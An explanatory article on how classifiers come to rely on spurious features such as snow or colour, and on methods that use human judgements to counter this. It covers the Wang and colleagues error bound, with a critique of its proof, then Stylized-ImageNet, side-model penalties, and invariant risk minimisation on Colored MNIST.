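# Using human judgements of similarity to make models robust to spurious features

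## Why training data alone may not show which input changes matter

Most image and text classifiers learn from examples that people have labelled. They can score well by relying on a *spurious feature*, a property of the input that predicts the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. For example, most photographs of cows contain grass, and *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes networks that recognise cows on grassland but miss them on a beach. Some remedies use information from people that the labels leave out, often in the form of *similarity judgements*, which are statements that two inputs count as the same for a task or that one pair is more alike than another.

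Wang, Huang and colleagues (2021) illustrate the difficulty in *Toward Learning Human-aligned Cross-domain Robust Models by Countering Misaligned Features* with a toy task in which a model has to tell triangles from circles. In the training data, colour goes with shape. For example, every triangle might be red and every circle blue. In the data the model is given later, colour and shape no longer go together. A rule based only on shape classifies every training example correctly, and so does a rule based only on colour. The two rules would classify a blue triangle differently, but the training data contain none.

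Ordinary training, or *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM), has no means of separating the two rules. It takes $n$ labelled examples $(x, y)$, a model $f$ with adjustable parameters $\theta$, and a loss $\ell$ that measures how wrong a prediction is, and it looks for the parameters that make the average loss smallest:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{(x,y)} \ell(f(x;\theta),\, y)$$

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) compares rules only by their average loss on the $n$ training examples. If the shape rule and the colour rule give the same answer on every input from the training source, this average is the same for both, whatever the loss and however large $n$ is. The choice between them matters only under *distribution shift*, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) observes that ERM estimates error on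 data from the training source, and so leaves performance on any other data open.

Whether shape or colour is the right feature to use depends on the task. Liu, Chaudhary and Wang (2023), in *Towards Trustworthy and Aligned Machine Learning*, pair one training set of triangles and circles with different test sets, and the useful rule changes with the test set. A factory that sorts parts by their paint would need the colour rule. A *feature* is any property of the input that a model could use, and a model has an *invariance* when its output stays the same as some aspect of the input changes. The shape rule is invariant to colour, whereas the colour rule is invariant to shape. Somebody has to say which invariance the task requires, so Liu and colleagues insist that anyone claiming robustness must specify what the model is robust against.

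A real network still learns some rule, and which rule it learns is not random. *What shapes feature representations?* (Hermann and Lampinen, 2020) trained image networks on pictures in which shape and colour both predicted the label perfectly. It then tested how well a linear classifier could read shape or colour from each network's *representation*, the list of numbers into which a network turns an input before making its prediction. In AlexNet, an older image network, colour was almost perfectly readable after training. Shape was much less readable, and in some layers it was harder to read than before training. When shape and texture both predicted the label, shape was more readable. This order (colour, shape, texture) matched how easily a linear classifier could read each feature from an untrained network.

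When two features predict the label equally well, a model therefore tends to rely on the one that is easier to extract. Hermann and Lampinen also found cases in which an easy feature suppressed a harder one that predicted the label better. Later work distinguishes *predictivity*, which is how often a feature agrees with the label, from *availability*, which is how easily a model can extract and use the feature. Predictivity has a formula, but availability is much harder to define, as *Sometimes less is more* (2026) acknowledges, and researchers have measured it in half a dozen ways. Neither quantity depends on what the labeller had in mind.

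### Huskies, wolves and snow

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) give the most often cited example in *Why Should I Trust You?*, a paper about a tool for explaining individual predictions. They hand-picked 20 training photographs so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They then trained a simple classifier on these photographs (logistic regression, using features from an early layer of an existing image network). On 60 other photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

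In one experiment, researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies, then tested whether people would notice its flaws. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had all taken some machine-learning coursework. Eight predictions were correct, but the classifier mislabelled a husky on snow and a wolf without snow. Before seeing any explanations, 10 students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow or the background as something it might be using. The students then saw the same photographs with the parts that had driven each prediction highlighted. Afterwards, only 3 trusted the classifier, and 25 mentioned the snow.

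Retellings tend to omit that the snow detector was made flawed on purpose. The essay *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* quotes a 2017 article that presents the flaw as an accident. It also collects decades of versions of an older story, about an army network that learned to recognise the weather instead of tanks, and concludes that the incident probably never happened.

The husky study is therefore good evidence that a classifier can rely on snow and that people can spot this when a picture highlights the snow, but weak evidence about how often classifiers come to rely on such features by accident. Anybody can also recognise snow once they see it. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) gives the main reason for caution in its title, which is that an explanation may be of little use to someone who does not already know what to look for.

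### Spurious features and misaligned features

Wang and colleagues call features like snow and colour *misaligned*, meaning that a model can use them to get the training labels right but people consider them irrelevant to the task. Their error bound for models that face a distribution shift assumes these features are already known. They explain that which features count as aligned is subjective and generally has nothing to do with the statistics of the problem.

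"Spurious" and "misaligned" often apply to the same feature, as they do to snow, and much of the literature uses them interchangeably. But a feature is spurious, as defined above, if its correlation with the label doesn't hold in other distributions, whereas it is misaligned if people think it shouldn't count.

Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, point out that minority groups attract a great deal of online abuse, so a comment that mentions such a group is more likely to be toxic, and that this correlation is stable across datasets. Using the correlation will therefore keep improving a filter's accuracy, but it will also lead the filter to penalise innocent comments that contain words like "gay" or "lesbian". Most people would say that mentioning a group should not count against a comment. The feature is thus misaligned with human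 judgement without being spurious, and average accuracy on new comments would not reveal the problem.

A feature can also be reasonable evidence in the training data but missing when the model is used. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) discusses a skin-lesion classifier that relied on the ink doctors draw around lesions they already suspect. A person looking at the same photograph could sensibly treat the ink as evidence, since it records a doctor's opinion. But the model was built to assess patients before a doctor does, when there is no ink. This is worse than the tie between shape and colour, because the ink may carry information that the rest of the image lacks. A model that ignores the ink would then score lower on data from the training source, so ordinary training would push towards the wrong rule.

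In a third sense, used by statisticians, a correlation is spurious when it is not causal. Bell and Wang give the example of the brightness of the night sky and the range of the tide. Neither causes the other, since the phase of the moon drives both, but a model that predicted tides from moonlight might do reasonably well. Bell and Wang surveyed 287 machine-learning papers on spurious correlations and found that only 12 relied on the causal sense. Far more judged a correlation by whether it generalises (126 papers), is relevant to the task (104), is harmful (80) or resembles human reasoning (53). A paper could count under several headings.

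People can say which features they consider relevant, but they cannot observe which correlations will hold in data nobody has collected. Their judgements therefore protect against distribution shift only to the extent that the features they dismiss are also the ones that change. Even relevance depends on how the task is framed. Bell and Wang reproduce a picture of a person holding up a tench, a freshwater fish, from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The person is irrelevant there because ImageNet has a class for "tench" but none for "angler".

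### Why a held-out test does not help

The usual way to test a model is to set aside some labelled examples at random, train on the rest, and measure accuracy on the held-out examples. This catches *overfitting*, where a model learns peculiarities of its training examples, so it does well on them but badly on new examples from the same source. More data of the same kind usually reduces overfitting.

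A spurious feature passes this test, because the held-out examples have it too. Geirhos and colleagues show this with a small network that learns to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules work: classifying by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. All three also work on new images from the same generator, so testing on those images can't show which rule the network uses. It was using position, and its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the objects.

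Ribeiro and colleagues give a less artificial example, in which the held-out test ranks two models in the wrong order. Both models classified newsgroup posts as being about Christianity or atheism. One was trained on the raw posts, in which email headers and authors' names reveal the subject, and the other on a version from which people had removed many of these clues. To see how the models would do in practice, the researchers collected 819 web pages on each subject, so guessing would score 50%.

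| Training data | Held-out newsgroup posts | New web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Raw posts | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned posts | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Anyone choosing by held-out accuracy would have picked the model that barely beats guessing on the web pages. A similar problem arose in medicine, where a network that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays from several hospitals did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. Geirhos and colleagues recount that it had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because hospitals differ in how common the disease is among their patients.

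D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure *underspecified* when it could return many models with about the same held-out accuracy. They retrained large networks for vision, medicine and language while varying only arbitrary choices such as the random seed, the number that fixes a network's starting weights. Held-out accuracy hardly changed, but the resulting models behaved differently on tests designed to probe particular weaknesses. A good held-out score is therefore evidence only about performance on new data from the same source. This limit also undermines attempts to repair models, because the data that researchers use to choose between corrected models often contain the same spurious correlation as the training data (Delzer and Bender, 2026, *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*).

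The evidence so far is mixed on whether larger models trained on more internet data rely less on spurious features. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 public models that link images to text. In one benchmark, UrbanCars, models must identify the type of car when both the background and a second object can be misleading. The score is *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the combination of class and spurious features where the model does worst. Model size correlated at 0.68 with ordinary ImageNet accuracy but at only 0.05 with worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars. The amount of training data correlated with worst-group accuracy at 0.41. Models trained on carefully filtered data beat those trained on a similar amount of unfiltered data by up to 25 percentage points, although somebody has to decide what the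 filter keeps.

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, looked for spurious features in general-purpose models without guessing them in advance. They started from questions about real photographs that GPT-4o had answered wrongly, and had people confirm which errors came from a misleading feature, such as an umbrella that makes "rainy" look right in a sunny scene. That left 124 questions. All 15 models they tested scored below the 40.7% expected from random answers, and the best scored 37.9%. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and selection explains some of the low scores because the questions began as one model's mistakes. But the same models scored between 64% and 85% on ordinary questions from the same sources.

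In their follow-up, further training on generated images that featured some of the 124 correlations raised one small model's score from 35.2% to 78.4% on correlations it had not trained on, though its overall performance dropped by 14%. This suggests people may not need to name every feature beforehand if they can supply enough varied examples of the problem.

People can supply the missing information about the wolf photographs in several forms. They can name a feature, such as the background, and declare it irrelevant. They can give each photograph a *group label* that records both the animal and whether there is snow, or sort the photographs into *environments*, subsets collected under different conditions, such as one per national park. They can edit a photograph to replace the snow with grass and state that the answer is still "wolf", which makes a *counterfactual pair*. They can outline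 the animal to mark the region that should count. Or they can pick which of three photographs differs most from the other two, an *odd-one-out judgement*, which does not require anyone to have thought of snow.

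## An error bound for features that people have named as irrelevant

The most direct way to supply the missing information is to name the irrelevant feature. Wang and colleagues assume someone has done this and derive a bound on a model's error on new data that depends on how much the model uses the named feature. The same derivation leads to two families of training methods that predate the theory.

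### Two labelling functions and three assumptions

There are two classes, 0 and 1, and two data distributions. The training examples come from the *source* $P_s$, and people will use the model on the *target* $P_t$. A *labelling function* assigns a label to every input. The human-aligned function $f_h$ gives the right label everywhere. The misaligned function $f_m$ is a different function that agrees with $f_h$ on every input from the source. In the example of triangles and circles, $f_h$ assigns labels by shape and $f_m$ by colour. Here $\theta$ stands for the whole model, so $\theta(x)$ is its prediction for $x$.

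The *active set* $A(f,x)$ is the smallest set of features that $f$ needs in order to give $x$ its label. For a red triangle, $A(f_h,x)$ contains only shape and $A(f_m,x)$ contains only colour. The formal definition looks for an input $\hat z$ that has the same label as $x$ but shares as few feature values with it as possible, and it keeps whatever the two still share:

$$A(f,x)=\{i:\hat z_i=x_i\},\qquad \hat z=\arg\min_{z:\,f(z)=f(x)}\big|\{i:z_i=x_i\}\big|$$

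This gives the intended answer when shape and colour have two values each, but it can fail when they have more. If $f_m$ counts both scarlet and crimson as red, then a scarlet triangle and a crimson circle have the same $f_m$ label but differ in both shape and exact colour, so the active set is empty. The rest of this section uses the verbal definition, which avoids this problem.

Two more quantities, each either 0 or 1, describe how the model relates to a labelling function near an example $x$ with label $y$.

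$$d(\theta,f,x)=\max_{z:\,z_{A(f,x)}=x_{A(f,x)}}|\theta(z)-f(z)|\qquad\qquad r(\theta,A(f,x))=\max_{z_{A(f,x)}}|\theta(z)-y|$$

To compute $d$, one keeps the features that $f$ uses, varies everything else, and looks for an input on which the model and $f$ disagree. If $x$ is a red triangle, $d(\theta,f_h,x)=0$ means that the model answers "triangle" for every triangle, whatever its colour, and so follows $f_h$ at $x$. To compute $r$, one changes only the features that $f$ uses and looks for a wrong answer. For example, $r(\theta,A(f_m,x))=1$ if the model answers "circle" when the same triangle is blue.

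Wang and colleagues then make three assumptions:

- **A1** collects the usual conditions for a generalisation bound. One version has a finite set $\Theta$ of candidate models, independent training examples, and a loss that counts mistakes. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, a model's error on the source exceeds its training error by at most $\phi=\sqrt{(\ln|\Theta|+\ln(1/\delta))/2n}$.
- **A2** states that a misaligned function exists: $y=f_h(x)$ for every input, and some $f_m\neq f_h$ satisfies $f_m(x)=f_h(x)$ for every $x$ from $P_s$.
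- **A3** states that if $\theta$ is not constant and $\theta(x)=y$, then $d(\theta,f_h,x)\cdot d(\theta,f_m,x)=0$. In other words, whenever the model is right, it is following shape or following colour.

### The bound

Under these assumptions, Theorem 3.1 states that with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$\epsilon_{P_t}(\theta)\;\le\;\hat\epsilon_{P_s}(\theta)+c(\theta)+\phi,\qquad c(\theta)=\frac1n\sum_{(x,y)}\mathbb 1[\theta(x)=y]\;r(\theta,A(f_m,x))$$

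The left side is the error on the target, and $\hat\epsilon_{P_s}$ is the error on the training examples. The new term $c(\theta)$ is the share of training examples that the model gets right but would get wrong after some change to the named feature.

Suppose there are 1,000 training figures, 1,000 candidate models and $\delta=0.05$. Then $\phi=\sqrt{(6.91+3.00)/2000}\approx0.07$. A model that makes no training errors has an ordinary bound of 0.07, but this covers only new figures from the source. If repainting would change 300 of its 1,000 correct answers, $c(\theta)=0.3$ and the bound on target error is about 0.37. The bound stays at 0.07 for a model that ignores colour, but exceeds 1 for a model that uses only colour and so guarantees nothing about its error.

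A real neural network belongs to a far larger set of candidates. Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026) point out in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that modern networks are typically so flexible, and their training sets so small by comparison, that the standard theorems can't explain why they work even on data from the training source. For such networks, the new bound is therefore useful mostly because it identifies a quantity to reduce.

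Estimating $c(\theta)$ requires knowing $f_m$, a requirement that Wang and colleagues call unavoidable by definition. It also requires searching through changes to the named feature. The search can stop at the first change that overturns the answer, and researchers can save more time by preparing one fixed set of altered images, though this loses some accuracy.

### Comparison with domain adaptation

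An older theory, developed for *domain adaptation* (moving a model from one data source to another), needs no named feature. Its bounds have roughly the form

$$\epsilon_{P_t}(\theta)\;\le\;\hat\epsilon_{P_s}(\theta)+D_\Theta(P_s,P_t)+\lambda+\phi'$$

Here $\lambda$ is the lowest combined error that any single candidate achieves on the two distributions. It is zero if the candidates include $f_h$, which is right everywhere. The term $D_\Theta$ uses pairs of candidate models to measure how much the distributions differ. It takes the largest gap, across all pairs, between how often the two models disagree on source inputs and how often they disagree on target inputs.

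If the target contains only blue triangles and red circles, the shape rule and the colour rule agree on every source example and disagree on every target example. That makes $D_\Theta=1$, so the older bound is useless for every model, including the one that uses only shape. But $c(\theta)$ depends on the particular model, and for the shape rule it is 0. Aaronson and colleagues give a simpler example, in which the top-left pixel is red in every training photograph and yellow in the test photographs. Nobody expects this to make a classifier of cats and dogs fail, but the older measure of difference can still be at its maximum.

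Theorem 3.2 relates the two terms:

$$c(\theta)\;\le\;D_\Theta(P_s,P_t)+q(\theta)$$

where $q(\theta)$ is the share of target examples that the model gets right but would get wrong after a change to the named feature. When colour never gives the right answer on the target, $q(\theta)$ is zero and $c(\theta)$ is at most $D_\Theta$. Otherwise the theorem leaves room for $c(\theta)$ to be the larger of the two. The two terms also need different information. One can estimate $D_\Theta$ from unlabelled target inputs without naming any feature, whereas $c(\theta)$ requires no target data but does require the name.

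Theorem 3.2 also requires assumption A4, that every target example shares its human-relevant features with at least one training example. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that learns to separate mammals from fish in photographs and then has to do so in sketches. If dolphins appear only in the sketches, we shouldn't expect the classifier to label them correctly.

Wang and colleagues also compared the two bounds with measured errors. In one experiment, they generated data in which a quarter of the features were correlated with the label in the training data but not in the test data. In the other, they tested how well a model could tell handwritten zeros from ones when the images had been altered by one of five attack methods. The bound with $c(\theta)$ was often closer to the test error than the bound with $D_\Theta$. But both experiments favoured $c(\theta)$, because the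 researchers had created the misleading features themselves in the first and had estimated $c(\theta)$ in the second with the same attacks that produced the test images.

### Does the proof work?

Theorem 3.1 does not list A4 as an assumption, but it needs a similar one. Its proof first uses A3 to show that the share of training examples on which the model does not follow $f_h$ is at most $\hat\epsilon_{P_s}(\theta)+c(\theta)$. It then infers a bound on the target error from this share using *uniform convergence*, the standard argument that a large sample resembles the distribution it came from. But the training examples came from the source, so the argument only supports a conclusion about the source.

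Suppose the task is to separate figures with corners from figures without, and the source contains only red triangles and blue circles. One possible model labels triangles "corners" and everything else "no corners". It makes no training errors and ignores colour, so $c(\theta)=0$, and A1 to A3 can all hold. The bound is 0.07, but on a target of squares the model is wrong every time.

A4 would rule out this case, but it is still too weak to guarantee the bound. If 10 of the 1,000 training figures had been squares, all of them misclassified, the training error would be 0.01 and the bound 0.08. A target of only squares would then satisfy A4, but the model would again misclassify every figure. A4 only requires that a matching training example exist, whereas the proof requires such examples to be equally common on both sides. Wang and colleagues make the same mistake in the proof of Theorem 3.2,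 where they use A4 to conclude that two counts are equal.

A3 is also hard to believe, since it leaves no room for a third feature. Suppose that the triangles in the source are also larger than the circles. A model that classifies only by size, ignoring shape and colour, gets every training figure right, and repainting changes none of its answers, so $c(\theta)=0$. A3 excludes this model by assumption, but nothing in ordinary training rules it out. Wang and colleagues accept that there is probably more than one source of misaligned features in practice, and leave that case to future work.

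A3 also rules out a mixture of the two rules. If the model gets some red triangle right by following shape and some blue circle right by following colour, it must answer "triangle" for every triangle and "circle" for everything blue. It can't do both for a blue triangle. The same argument applied to red circles rules out the opposite combination. So if every shape can come in every colour, a model with no training errors must follow a single rule, and $c(\theta)$ is either 0 or 1. The value of 0.3 in the worked example is impossible under a strict reading of A3.

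A real model could easily produce it, for example by using colour for small figures and shape for large ones when 30% of the training figures are small. On a target with only small figures in swapped colours, this model would always be wrong, even though its bound is 0.37.

A simpler assumption would fix all these problems: only the named features change between source and target, and the correct label never depends on them. The sum $\hat\epsilon_{P_s}(\theta)+c(\theta)$ equals the share of training figures that the model gets wrong under the least favourable repainting. Whether a figure belongs to that share depends on everything about it except its colour, and under the new assumption all of that has the same distribution in the target as in the source. Uniform convergence then gives the bound of Theorem 3.1 without A3 or A4, and the 0.37 holds. However, the guarantee does not cover any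 change that people left off the list.

Aaronson and colleagues prove a related result that doesn't require anyone to name the irrelevant features. They consider rules that depend on only a few features. If the features used by the true rule or by the learned rule have the same distribution in training and test data, a learned rule that fits enough training examples will also do well on the test data, however much the other features change. The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the total number of features.

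A model can fail even if the features of the true rule match. Suppose the label is $x_1$, and a second feature $x_2$ is always 0 in training. The rule "$x_1$ if $x_2=0$, otherwise the opposite" fits the training data perfectly but is always wrong when $x_2=1$. So it matters which features the model uses, and $c(\theta)$ measures this for features that somebody has named.

### Altering the named feature during training

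Theorem 3.1 suggests training for a small sum of training error and $c(\theta)$. Since that sum is the error under the least favourable change to the named feature, one can minimise it directly, with an ordinary loss $\ell$ in place of the count of mistakes:

$$\min_\theta\;\frac1n\sum_{(x,y)}\;\max_{z\in Q(x)}\ell(\theta(z),y)$$

The set $Q(x)$ contains all versions of $x$ that differ only in the named feature. If that feature is colour and $x$ is a red triangle, $Q(x)$ contains the triangle in every available colour. At each step, the training procedure finds the version with the highest loss and adjusts the model to do better on it, keeping the label "triangle". This is *worst-case data augmentation*. Adversarial training uses the same procedure, but with tiny changes to pixels. Group DRO and Learning from Failure reweight training examples instead of altering them, and can be derived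 in the same way under further assumptions.

The method makes sense only if the changes don't alter the correct label. Wang and colleagues give two ways to ensure this. Either $f_h$ and $f_m$ use separate features, as with an animal and its background, or the changes stay within limits that don't affect $f_h$. Texture belongs to the second case, because a large enough change to a dog's "texture" would replace its body with a dolphin's, and then people couldn't be sure of the label either.

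### Texture as a named feature

Texture is also the best-known example of a feature that researchers named as irrelevant and then altered. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made 1,280 images in which shape and texture conflict, such as a cat's shape covered in elephant skin. They asked participants to click on the category they saw and told them that there was no right answer. When people chose either the shape or the texture category, they chose shape 95.9% of the time. The figure was 22.1% for ResNet-50, a standard image network trained on ImageNet, and ranged from 17.2% to 42.9% for three other networks.

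Stylized-ImageNet is a dataset built to change this. It contains every ImageNet photograph redrawn in the style of a painting picked at random from a collection of 79,434, with the original label kept. An image of a lemur then has the outline of a lemur and the brushwork of an unrelated painting, so local texture no longer helps to predict the class. Each photograph receives only one random style, so the change to the named feature, texture, is random rather than worst-case.

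To check that the texture cues were gone, they used a network limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels. On ordinary ImageNet, its top five predictions included the right class 70.0% of the time. This fell to 10.0% when they trained and tested it on the stylised images.

ResNet-50 trained on the stylised images chose shape 81% of the time on the conflict images. It was also more robust to almost every distortion the researchers tried, such as noise and changes in contrast, though not to blurring. Training the model to ignore one named feature therefore also helped with several changes that nobody had named and that were not in its training data. Training on both the stylised and the original images lowered the error score on a standard set of corrupted photographs from 76.7 to 69.3.

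A network trained only on stylised images classified ordinary images with 60.2% accuracy, compared with 76.1% for the standard network. Training on both kinds and then fine-tuning on ordinary ImageNet raised accuracy to 76.7%.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) question this diagnosis in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They argue that forcing a network to choose between two conflicting cues confounds the measurement, so they instead suppressed shape, texture or colour and measured how much performance fell. These networks turned out to rely mainly on *local* shape, and newer designs and training methods reduced this reliance considerably. They also found that medical imaging models relied more on colour, and models for satellite and aerial images relied more on texture.

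If Burgert and colleagues are right, Stylized-ImageNet may have worked partly for a different reason than its makers gave. Repainting a photograph disturbs small outlines as well as texture, so it may reduce reliance on both local shape and texture. People can apparently pick a useful change to the images while being wrong about which feature the network was using. The bound offers no guarantee in that case, since it assumes that $f_m$ is known.

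### Penalising what a side model can read

The second family of methods works on the model's representation and leaves the images alone. It splits the model into an encoder $e$, which produces the representation, and a decoder $d$, which makes the prediction from it (this $d$ is unrelated to the distance above). A second, smaller *side model* $f_m'$ reads the same representation. Training then minimises

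$$\frac1n\sum_{(x,y)}\Big[\ell\big(d(e(x)),y\big)-\ell\big(f_m'(e(x)),y\big)\Big]$$

over the encoder and decoder, while the side model separately learns to predict as well as it can. The minus sign rewards the encoder whenever the side model does badly. If the side model can pick up only colour, the encoder does best by discarding colour and keeping shape, since the decoder can still recognise triangles from shape while the side model has to guess.

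The side model must be restricted, because one that could also pick up shape would predict the label from shape, and the penalty would then push the encoder to discard information the decoder needs. People contribute their knowledge by choosing which features the side model can detect. For example, *Learning De-biased Representations with Biased Representations* (Bahng and colleagues, 2019) uses a side network that processes only small patches of the image, which limits it mostly to texture and other local detail.

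Alternatively, the side model can predict where an example came from. Domain-adversarial training, which Ganin and colleagues introduced in 2016, penalises a representation if the side model can use it to tell, for example, photographs from sketches. This method requires domain labels instead of named features, and it treats anything that distinguishes the domains as irrelevant. If triangles are more common in one domain than in the other, shape helps to identify the domain, so the penalty also works against the shape rule.

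Wang and colleagues combine the two families. For each training image, their method finds the altered version with the highest loss. The side model learns to distinguish originals from altered versions, while the main model learns to classify both and to make them harder for the side model to distinguish. Ideally, the main model's representation then contains no information about the alteration.

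### The nine-class experiment

They tested the combination on ImageNet images grouped into nine broad classes, following the set-up of Bahng and colleagues. They measured ordinary accuracy, accuracy with extra weight on images with unusual texture, and accuracy on ImageNet-A (photographs that most ImageNet networks get wrong) and ImageNet-Sketch (drawings). The table gives percentages for most of the methods.

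| Method | Ordinary | Texture-weighted | ImageNet-A | Sketch | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 90.8 | 88.8 | 24.9 | 41.1 | 61.40 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 88.4 | 86.6 | 24.6 | 40.5 | 60.03 |
| ReBias (patch-based side model) | 91.9 | 90.5 | 29.6 | 41.8 | 63.45 |
| Mixup | 92.5 | 91.2 | 29.1 | 40.6 | 63.35 |
| AugMix | 92.9 | 91.7 | 31.5 | 41.4 | 64.38 |
| Worst-case training only | 92.5 | 91.3 | 28.5 | 43.0 | 63.83 |
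| Side model only | 93.1 | 92.2 | 30.0 | 42.5 | 64.45 |
| Combined method | 93.3 | 92.0 | 29.6 | 43.2 | 64.53 |

The combined method has the highest average, 3.13 points above the plain network. But it is only 0.15 points above AugMix, a general-purpose method that trains on blends of randomly altered copies of each image, and 0.08 points above its own side-model component. Wang and colleagues report no error bars, so these two small leads aren't enough to rank the methods. The leads also depend on which tests are included. AugMix is ahead by 1.9 points on ImageNet-A and behind by 1.8 on the sketches. The earlier set-up did not include the sketch test, and without it AugMix would have the higher average.

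Even the gain over the plain network is hard to interpret as robustness. The combined method improved accuracy on sketches by 2.1 points, but it also improved ordinary accuracy by 2.5 points, so some of the gain may come from a better classifier. The figures for the plain network, Stylized-ImageNet and ReBias on the first three tests also exactly match those in Bahng and colleagues' paper, so they probably come from that paper's training runs, whereas the combined method's figures come from new ones.

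The weak result for Stylized-ImageNet is more informative about the value of naming features. Stylized-ImageNet targets texture, but it did slightly worse than the plain network on all four tests, including the one that gives extra weight to unusual textures. Mixup, which blends pairs of images and targets no particular feature, did better than Stylized-ImageNet on all four, though by only 0.1 points on sketches. The choice of tests also matters here. In Bahng and colleagues' own comparison, Stylized-ImageNet did best on artificially corrupted images, a test that Wang and colleagues left out. On this evidence, naming a feature correctly doesn't guarantee an improvement, and untargeted changes to images can work at least as well.

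### Choosing the alterations is prior knowledge too

In their discussion, Wang and colleagues state that human-aligned learning "may not be solvable in general without prior knowledge", because the data don't determine whether shape or colour is the right rule. They then write that their own method doesn't require such knowledge and works on certain benchmarks. The algorithm still needs someone to choose a set $Q(x)$ of permitted alterations, although nobody had to inspect the nine classes and name a misleading feature such as snow.

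They chose *frequency perturbations*. Any image is a sum of smooth, large-scale variation (low frequencies) and fine detail (high frequencies). A radius marks the boundary between the two, and the perturbations use several radii. They drew on earlier work by Wang and others, which found that image networks use high-frequency detail that people can barely see. Training a network to give the same answer when such detail changes assumes that the detail doesn't matter to the label.

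This assumption is reasonable for photographs of everyday objects, because people recognise a blurred dog as a dog. It could be harmful for a model that looks for hairline fractures in X-rays, where fine detail may be the only evidence of a fracture. Wang and colleagues mention scientific discovery at the level of molecules as a case where a model should perhaps outperform human vision.

Their method therefore replaces knowledge about a particular dataset with general knowledge about human vision, which is easier to supply and carries over from one set of everyday photographs to the next. But the method misses any misleading feature that the perturbations don't change. The snow behind a wolf is a large pale area that remains visible when fine detail is removed, so a classifier could pass every frequency test and still rely on snow to recognise wolves.

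## Coloured digits and the limits of learning invariance from data alone

People can also record only where each example came from, without naming the irrelevant features, and leave the learner to work out which features are reliable. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) motivate the idea in *Invariant Risk Minimization* with photographs of cows and camels. Suppose 80% of the cows photographed in one country stand on green pasture, and 90% of those in another. Grass is a strong clue in both countries, but its strength varies, whereas a cow's shape identifies it equally well in both. If researchers pool and shuffle the photographs, as they usually do, the learner can't detect this difference.

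### One classifier for every environment

*Invariant risk minimisation* (IRM) splits the model into a representation $\Phi$ and a classifier $w$ that predicts the label from it. Let $R^e$ be the average loss in environment $e$. The method looks for the pair with the lowest total loss, but accepts a representation only if a single classifier is the best possible one in every environment:

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\;\sum_{e}R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } e$$

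With the usual losses, the best classifier predicts the average label for each value of the representation. The constraint therefore requires each value to have the same average label in every environment where it occurs. Unlike domain-adversarial training, IRM allows one environment to contain more triangles than another, if a triangle is equally likely to have a given label in both.

Arjovsky and colleagues give a small numerical example. A cause $X_1$ has variance $\sigma^2$, the outcome $Y$ is $X_1$ plus noise of the same variance, and $X_2$ is $Y$ plus noise of variance 1. So $X_2$ is an effect of $Y$. There are two environments, with $\sigma^2=10$ and $\sigma^2=20$, and the best linear rule for predicting $Y$ has these coefficients:

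| Features used | $\sigma^2=10$ | $\sigma^2=20$ |
|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ only | 1 | 1 |
| $X_2$ only | 0.952 | 0.976 |
| $X_1$ and $X_2$ | 0.09 and 0.91 | 0.05 and 0.95 |

Only the first rule is the same in both training environments. A rule that uses both features is more accurate in each, but it relies mostly on $X_2$ and fails if anything other than $Y$ changes $X_2$. A model that ignores its input and always predicts the average can also be invariant, so the objective must still include the loss.

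The constraint is awkward to enforce, because checking it means finding the best classifier for each environment every time the representation changes. The practical version, IRMv1, fixes the classifier as multiplication by a single number $w$, set to 1, and adds a penalty:

$$\min_\Phi\;\sum_e\Big[R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w|w=1}R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2\Big]$$

The gradient indicates whether multiplying all the model's outputs by slightly more or less than 1 would lower the loss in environment $e$. If it would, the model is underconfident or overconfident there, so its classifier is not the best one for that environment. The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty.

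### Colored MNIST

The best-known test of IRM uses MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Arjovsky and colleagues label the digits 0 to 4 as 0 and the digits 5 to 9 as 1, then flip a quarter of the labels at random. They colour an image red if its final label is 1 and green if it is 0, but give the wrong colour to 20% of images in one training environment, 10% in the other and 90% in the test environment.

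| Feature | Right in environment 1 | Right in environment 2 | Right in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape of the digit | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Colour | 80% | 90% | 10% |

The flipped labels make this problem harder than the one with red triangles and blue circles, where colour and shape predict the label equally well. In the pooled training data, colour predicts the correct label 85% of the time and shape only 75%, so ordinary training favours colour.

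The penalty can reverse this preference. A model that uses only colour and is 85% confident in every prediction matches its accuracy on the pooled data, but it is overconfident in the first environment and underconfident in the second, so its penalty is about 0.015. A model that uses only shape and is always 75% confident has no penalty. The colour model's loss, summed over the two environments, is lower by about 0.28, so the shape model has the lower IRMv1 objective once $\lambda$ exceeds about 19.

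| Model | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
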